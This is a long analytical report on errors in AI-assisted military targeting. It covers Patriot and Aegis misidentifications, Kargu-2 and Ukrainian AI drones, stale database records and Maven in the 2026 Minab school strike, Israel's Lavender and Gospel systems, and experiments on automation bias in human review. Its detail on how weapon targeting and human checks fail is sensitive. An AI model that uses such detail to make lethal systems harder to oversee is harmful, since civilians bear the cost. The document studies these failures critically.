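The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery isolated. The largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and training had taught crews to trust the software, which made automation bias more likely. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

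According to Hawley's 2007 report, earlier tests had also revealed the classification errors, but software upgrades did not fully correct them and crew training did not cover them. Ding traces this to a development process in which operators tried the system only when its design had become slow and expensive to change. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. This prevented further accidents, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but Hawley thinks the rule would often have left too little time to stop one.

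### What carries over to machine learning

Investigators could read Patriot's rules and identify which were too broad. A learned model has no such list, and retraining it to fix one mistake may introduce others. It may also respond to a painted pattern or a patch of sand that no engineer would have written into a rule. But a model trained on good pictures may recognise a Tornado from details that crude rules about speed and descent ignore. So Patriot's 18% is not an estimate of the error rate of newer weapons.

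Both rule-based systems and trained models can fail when they are used in conditions they were not designed for. Rules written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world failed over Kuwait for much the same reason that a model trained in the desert may fail in a city. A missing signal is ambiguous in both kinds of system, since a transponder may be silent because the aircraft is an enemy or because a fuse has blown. In both, when real targets are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most of the targets the software identifies are false.

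In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding cites a reconstruction in which the software, without alerting the crew, may have reassigned the airliner's track number to a Navy aircraft that was landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the Navy aircraft's data. If so, the sensors were accurate and the error was in matching their data to the right aircraft. This reconstruction remains uncertain, and Ding also blames a display that made crews work out changes in altitude for themselves.

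### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People who claim that an autonomous weapon has already killed people often point to the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The claims come from two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator.

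This wording describes how the weapons were set up but does not identify a particular attack that a Kargu-2 carried out by itself. The phrase "significant casualties" in the passage refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, not to people killed by the Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

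Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, denied after the UN report appeared that the drone could strike autonomously. But according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, STM had said that the Kargu used machine learning to classify objects and so select and engage targets. The case is decent evidence that such a weapon reached a battlefield, but it doesn't show how often the weapon chose the wrong target.

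### AI-guided drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

Recognition software has become common in Ukraine because it can steer a drone after jamming cuts off the operator. According to Trench Art, a publication on the war, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 in small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by video link, and in 2026 in longer-range fixed-wing drones. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the software is used in the last several hundred metres of an attack.

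CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that these weapons typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard uses "task-level autonomy" to mean tracking, navigation and steering onto the target. When a pilot has picked the target, the main recognition risk is that the drone will lose it and follow something else, as the Lancet did.

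The risk grows when the software also decides what counts as a target. A Ukrainian ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) that the country's long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures, then analyse live video to identify military equipment. Russia's V2U reportedly goes further and chooses its own targets. Just Security reads current US policy as not authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not said directly that it has none in use. The Pentagon is reportedly developing autonomous armed jet skis under the name Project Whiplash.

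The performance figures from Ukraine are hit rates. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most first-person-view drone units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time in 2024, and that the rate for new pilots was as low as 10%. The official blamed the misses mainly on jamming and predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80%. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that AI-assisted drones are three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. Neither source reports how often drones attack the wrong target.

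To measure how often drones misidentify targets, someone would have to establish what each drone attacked and what it should have attacked, including in places that only the enemy can reach. The accounts from Ukraine's ministry, the UN panel and STM do not include a misidentification rate or document any civilian deaths caused by a recognition error in an AI-guided drone. The lack of documented deaths is weak evidence of safety, because a drone usually destroys itself along with any record it has not transmitted.

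CNA's 2018 report *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about military AI ignore the larger process around each weapon, and that the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire behind those fears is low. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats recognition software as if it acted alone. But Patriot was part of such a process, with flight procedures, identification codes and a headquarters, and several of these safeguards failed on the same night. A drone that operates on its own after jamming has cut its link has even fewer safeguards.

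### Numbers and swarms

Breaking Defense describes an ambition to deploy about a million AI-assisted drones. If only one in 1,000 attacked the wrong people and killed two of them, 2,000 people would die by mistake during the war. Because these deaths would be spread across 1,000 attacks, they might attract less attention than the bombing of a single school.

A swarm, a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements, could make many of these errors in one operation. STM says 20 Kargus can work together, according to The Independent, and Anduril advertises teams of drones under one operator. If 100 drones used the first recogniser in the table to search the region with 9,900 civilian and 100 military vehicles, and each attacked a different vehicle that triggered an alert, about 68 would hit civilian vehicles. If every vehicle held two people and none survived, about 135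 civilians would die, even though the software wrongly flags only 2% of civilian vehicles.

Sharing information can make this worse or better. If ten drones look at each vehicle and one alert is enough to mark it as a target, the chance of wrongly marking a civilian vehicle rises from 2% to 18%, assuming independent errors. About 95% of the marked vehicles would then be civilian. If two drones look and both must alert, the swarm still finds 90 of the 100 military vehicles and marks only about four civilian ones. But if common-mode error makes both drones misjudge the same vehicles, the second look removes none of the 198 false alerts.

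## Outdated and wrong data in AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces keep target lists for years, and in that time a barracks may become a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab that US intelligence still listed as a naval facility.

### How software assembles a target list

Most fixed targets, such as bases and arms factories, enter a target list long before a war. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each location has a reference number and an agency responsible for its entry, which analysts update using satellite images, intercepted communications and informants' reports. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often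 relies on manual updates, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

The Maven Smart System combines such records with live feeds from drones and satellites. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that its image recognition is mainly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Planners choose a fixed site in advance, so a human analyst has usually labelled it already, perhaps many years earlier. Maven then maps the site alongside the other candidates and ranks them by importance. Claude scans and summarises documents for the system. According to CSIS, language models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts work out possible courses of action.

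Maven makes targeting much faster. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, told an interviewer that his staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which may be true when the data are good. But Maven also removes much of the work of copying records between systems by hand, and people doing that work have a chance to notice that a record is seven years old.

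### Why an old record can look reliable

A building's coordinates stay accurate after its use changes, so an outdated entry can look very precise. Unless the designers display the age of each record, an entry from 2012 may also look much like a detection made that morning. Software that ranks sites by military value can make these errors more dangerous, because a school mislabelled as a naval headquarters will rise towards the top of the list, while one mislabelled as a disused shed will probably never come up.

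A map symbol, a written summary and a strike plan may all derive from one database entry, so a commander who sees that they match has still seen only one source. MIDB also holds the American no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times. A school not recorded as one would therefore be missing from those lists, a common-mode error in which one wrong entry defeats two safeguards.

Outdated entries are more likely to stay on a target list when the list is too long for staff to recheck. Suppose that 1% of the military sites in a database change to civilian use each year, and that nobody has updated the entries for seven years. About 7% of them are now wrong. If staff have time to recheck 100 sites before the war starts, they can check all of a 100-site list and remove the seven or so civilian sites. With a list of 1,000, they leave 900 entries unchecked, and about 60 civilian sites stay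 on it. Software that makes it practical to attack far more sites than staff can check can therefore lead to more attacks on civilian sites, even if it introduces no errors itself.

In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, and staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017 and took more than a year. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with a more automated database, MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule.

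### How a school stayed on the list

Satellite images, videos and the school's own website document what stood at Minab and what happened to it. Almost everything known about what went on inside the American targeting system comes from unnamed officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy base, on land that had once belonged to the base. Investigators who studied satellite images give slightly different dates for when the school was separated from it. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The work appears to have been complete by 2017, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report published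 by the Los Angeles Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. Reuters found that the school also had a website and years of online activity, in a report published by Aaj TV as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*.

An American analyst noticed the changes and made a note of them in 2019, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

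Officials have also blamed old imagery, which the New York Times reported was seven years out of date. Newer images might have prompted another look, but images from 2019 would already have shown the walls and the pitch, which were enough to raise doubts. The failure seems to lie at least as much in the step between noticing a change and correcting the database.

### From the database to the missiles

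In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and that it became a recommended target for the first day.

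They also said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. This work includes judging how well each target fits the aims of the operation. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on the Minab entry, or whether the people who approved the strike had more time than those who drew up the list.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. In US practice, lawyers review proposed targets and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them, according to the Washington Post. It's unclear who approved this one. Commanders can also order a formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target, but US doctrine doesn't require it. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it's unclear whether it used the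 formal procedure, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Albergotti describes another possible check, in which software compares old and new satellite images of a target. Human reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike, and they can ask for this comparison if something seems odd. But a reviewer who has only outdated information has little reason to ask. Running the comparison automatically for every target would avoid this problem.

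The Pentagon also had civilian-harm teams whose job was to prevent such strikes. They helped draw up no-strike lists, checked that targets were military and suggested smaller weapons where civilians were nearby (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry say that no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, which they attribute partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. A review might not have saved the school, but checking the surrounding area for civilians was more likely to find it than rechecking the same database entry.

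American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Two of their Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., but Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The strike killed his two sons, aged seven and eight.

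The public evidence for American responsibility is strong. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and a verified video shows one hitting the naval base beside the school. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places struck within 5 kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, which suggests that planners chose each building individually.

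### How many people died

There is no final death toll. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the most detailed count, which comes from Minab's general prosecutor. He counted 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, but later reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

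Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press story in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. The UN experts attribute at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in another city, Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total. Most of these figures come from Iranian officials, and outsiders have only partly checked them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched some names and ages on lists of the dead with labels on body bags and caskets. The counts of children vary much less than the totals.

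### The official findings

The Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October 2026. Investigators submitted it in April, according to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, and officials later said it had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth have told Pentagon staff they intend to hold it back until after the congressional elections of 3 November. The Pentagon says publicly that the investigation is still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have little force as long as the Pentagon could describe the work as incomplete.

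The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

On 17 September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and so ruled out a stray missile or blast damage from the base. They also judged that the failure to verify the target was reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

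An attacker can be reckless in this sense and still have been mistaken about what the building was. A driver who speeds through a village at night and kills someone by accident can still be guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that the strike cannot be a blameless mistake, even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

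One detail of the UN findings fits poorly with the other accounts. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg spoke of an old classification and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building was on file as a factory, and another thought planners might have confused it with a nearby arms depot. The exact wording of the faulty entry will remain uncertain until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

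### Did AI contribute?

The first official accounts played down the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official warned in the Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades.

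Bloomberg's later sources, who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, gave AI a larger role. They said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

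These positions are less opposed than they sound. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven generated the naval label itself, and if it passed on the entry it was given, it may have worked as its makers intended. The officials' complaint is that people stopped making checks they thought the software made for them. Experiments on overreliance make this plausible as a general pattern, but they cannot establish what happened at Centcom. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and according to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier.

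Stale data can cause a wrongful strike without any AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. Minab looks like the same failure in a much faster campaign. AI may have made the error more likely there by allowing planners to handle ten times as many targets with fewer people looking at each.

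Claude's role is even harder to establish. According to the New York Times, it helps other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that it apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign and said people would always make the final decision to shoot.

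Even the armed forces may be unable to work out what part software played in a strike. After American attacks in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official said AI had helped find the targets, but Centcom later said it "did not know" whether AI had, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without a record of which recommendations came from software and who checked them, investigators must rely on the memories of the people involved.

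Some experts propose more automation, such as routinely checking every target against public maps. This would probably have flagged the Minab school, which was easy to find online, but it would help less with a village clinic that has no website. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for it.

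### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has reportedly used AI to list people as well as places. The main account of this system, called Lavender, is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on similarities to known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people.

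According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The phone errors are another case of outdated data, since the records were correct until the phones changed hands.

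Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check might catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would not catch a male police officer listed by mistake.

The Gospel, a separate system, recommends buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day. The army has described the Gospel as a tool for producing targets quickly, with an analyst checking its recommendations.

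In its response to Abraham's findings, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts agree on the main points, but the officers are anonymous, and neither they nor the army has released the data behind the 90% figure.

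### Error and policy

The officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on some senior commanders. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 described an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023, but said its strikes were lawful. Deaths that Israeli commanders expected and accepted under these rules resulted from policy rather than error.

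Suppose that ten strikes each kill one supposed junior militant and 15 bystanders, and that one of the ten targets is not a militant. The strikes kill 151 people who are not militants. Of these, 16 die because of the mistaken identity: the misidentified man and the 15 people near him. A perfectly accurate target list would prevent those 16 deaths but not the other 135, which occur in strikes on real militants.

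Abraham's sources describe further errors within this policy. Sometimes a man left his home after the alert that he was there but before the bombing, so the strike killed only his family or neighbours. Estimates of how many civilians were in a house could be based on who had lived there before the war, even though displaced families had since moved in. Any deaths beyond such an estimate were unintended.

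Published accounts attribute the deaths at Minab to error. None suggests that American commanders knew the building was full of children and judged the strike worthwhile. Officials still affected how likely the error was, because they chose the pace of the campaign and the number of staff who might have caught it.

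## Why human operators fail to catch machine errors

An operator can reliably stop a wrongful strike recommended by a machine only if five conditions are all met. The operator has to notice that there is something to question, understand what the recommendation is based on, have evidence from another source, have time to compare that evidence with the recommendation, and be free to refuse. Requiring human approval for every strike doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. If each one held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time.

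### What a reviewer needs

Operators are most likely to miss an error when the machine raises no alert. When people fail to act because nothing prompted them, psychologists call it an error of omission. A Maven user can reject a yellow box but has little reason to study the parts of the picture without one. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which software that filters the options can remove some before the commander knows they exist. In classic automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know that AI in a system adjacent to nuclear command, such as an intelligence sensor, has shaped their view of a crisis.

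A reviewer who sees only the label "launcher, 94%" can't tell whether the model relied on the vehicle's outline or on the sand around it. Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target isn't verifying anything, because the officer can't inspect the premises that led to it. This is true when the officer sees only a label, but an interface can also show the images, intercepts and dates behind it.

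Even when operators understand a recommendation well, they need independent information to check it against. For example, they could not have verified the outdated entry behind the Minab strike by consulting the entry itself.

A reviewer who is allowed to reject a machine's targets may still be pressured to approve them. Suppose that software proposes 10,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and that a careful reviewer judges 95% of both the valid and the wrong ones correctly. The reviewer stops 95 wrongful strikes but also rejects 495 valid targets. A commander who later learns that the reviewer rejected about five valid targets for every wrong one may tell the reviewer to trust the machine more. Losing those valid targets may well be justified, since a wrongful strike can be far worse than a missed target, but a reviewer judged on output will feel pressure to approve more. Overriding the equipment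 takes some nerve even without such orders, as it did for Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and software proposes 60 targets an hour. Checking them all would take ten people working without a pause. One person could properly check only six an hour, and would have one minute for each target if required to sign off on all 60.

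In practice, ten people are too few. If each reviewer rests for ten minutes an hour, each can check only five targets an hour, so the force needs 12 on duty. Covering the full day in eight-hour shifts takes 36 people, or about 50 if everyone has two days off a week. Having two people check each target separately would double that to about 100.

An army could assign 100 people to review targets, but part of Maven's appeal is that about 20 people can do the work of 2,000. If those 20 spent a whole eight-hour shift reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have less than ten minutes for each. Responsible Statecraft says that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. That depends on what verification involves. At ten minutes per target, 21 people could do it in one shift, but if each target needs a full day of work with old imagery and other records, it would take 1,000 people.

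The best-known example of hurried review is disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites later Washington Post reporting and concludes that early accounts of reviewers spending only seconds on each target from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. It argues that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

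It is also unclear how much time pressure distorts the judgement of operators who do get to check a machine's output. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) claims that on-the-loop human supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a more mixed result. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but participants gave the AI's suggestions more weight, and their performance fell sharply when those suggestions were wrong. The way the researchers simulated time pressure may partly explain why the frequency did not change.

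### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It includes errors of omission, in which people miss problems the machine fails to flag, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either can kill people, depending on the advice. For example, a reviewer who distrusts the software may reject its mistaken recommendation to strike a school, but may also approve a strike after dismissing its correct warning that the target is a school.

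Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of the ten, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers they received a suggestion and could change their minds. The researchers attributed the suggestion to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the suggestion was right. In a control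 condition, participants got no suggestion and could not change their answer.

Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate varied with an index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

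About half of the suggestions were correct, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was often sensible. The experiment therefore measures reliance on AI better than it measures automation bias. It also tested civilians on a single short task with no lives at stake.

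### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier pictures, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences. They made these errors even though the picture they were looking at was enough to determine the right answer.

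The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the 44.4% figure would mean that cadets rejected its correct advice almost nine times out of ten. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often. The count probably includes cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, which would make the true rate of aversion much lower.

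The comparison has other weaknesses. The cadets were the 45% of those invited who volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The design could not detect errors of omission.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to a real targeting decision. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a realistic copy of an AI targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many bystanders were likely to die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against drawing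 too much from a single study, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire a remote-controlled gun. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the decisions, which suggests the trainees paid them little attention, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

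Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted what they saw. The trainees could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, while an officer who approves a building from a list usually has much less independent evidence. This may partly explain why the experiments look more reassuring than the accounts from Gaza and Minab. Participants in a short experiment also haven't worked a double shift and don't have a commander waiting for the next target, which may be another reason.

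### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but the cruiser's crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. They had only minutes to decide. The ship fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran disputes the American account that this was a mistake.

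Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. This account probably overstates what Aegis did. The system supplied readings such as altitude and transponder codes, and the crew had to work out the type of aircraft from them. If the reconstruction cited by Ding is right, the crew also mistook another aircraft's data for the airliner's, so they erred by trusting the wrong data rather than by rejecting correct output.

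The ship's sensors had collected correct information that should have made the crew hold fire. The crew had noticed the aircraft and were free to wait, but they were in the middle of a battle, expected an attack, and had little time and a poorly designed display. A human check can therefore introduce an error that was not in the machine's data.

### Rare errors and lost skills

Better software can make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer checks 48 a day, at ten minutes each, the reviewer will see an error about once a month. Staying alert under these conditions is difficult, and the reviewer gets little practice in recognising mistakes.

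Nuclear warning is an extreme case, because an officer may spend a career without seeing a real attack. If the system raises one false alarm a year, an officer with 20 years of service has seen 20 alarms, all false. The officer may then dismiss the next one too quickly, which is the opposite of automation bias. This habit would usually prevent a disaster, but it would make a real warning less useful.

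People may also lose the skills they need to check the machine. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that soldiers who leave difficult ethical judgements to software will lose the ability to make them. They compare this ability to a muscle that wastes away without use. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show whether soldiers lose the ability, or how quickly.

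The same could happen with more technical skills. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental workload also encourage people to hand over their judgement. An analyst who has only ever confirmed the software's yellow boxes may miss errors that a predecessor with years of experience finding launchers in raw images might have noticed. The newer analyst will also struggle if the software fails. Regular practice without the software should help, but it takes some of the time the software was meant to save.

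### Would training and better displays solve the problem?

The West Point results suggest that training may help, although they cannot show that it caused the difference. But cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it is usually reasonable to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether a particular suggestion was right, so it could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad. Officers who learn to trust tested systems will still be misled if the tests did not cover the conditions they are fighting in.

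Training also cannot give operators more time or independent evidence. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A reviewer with one minute per target can agree with this guidance and still be unable to follow it.

Better interfaces can help operators understand. In the Israeli experiments, participants who saw more detailed information no longer favoured human sources over the software, but this does not show that the detail helped them reject wrong targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make users check the evidence for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

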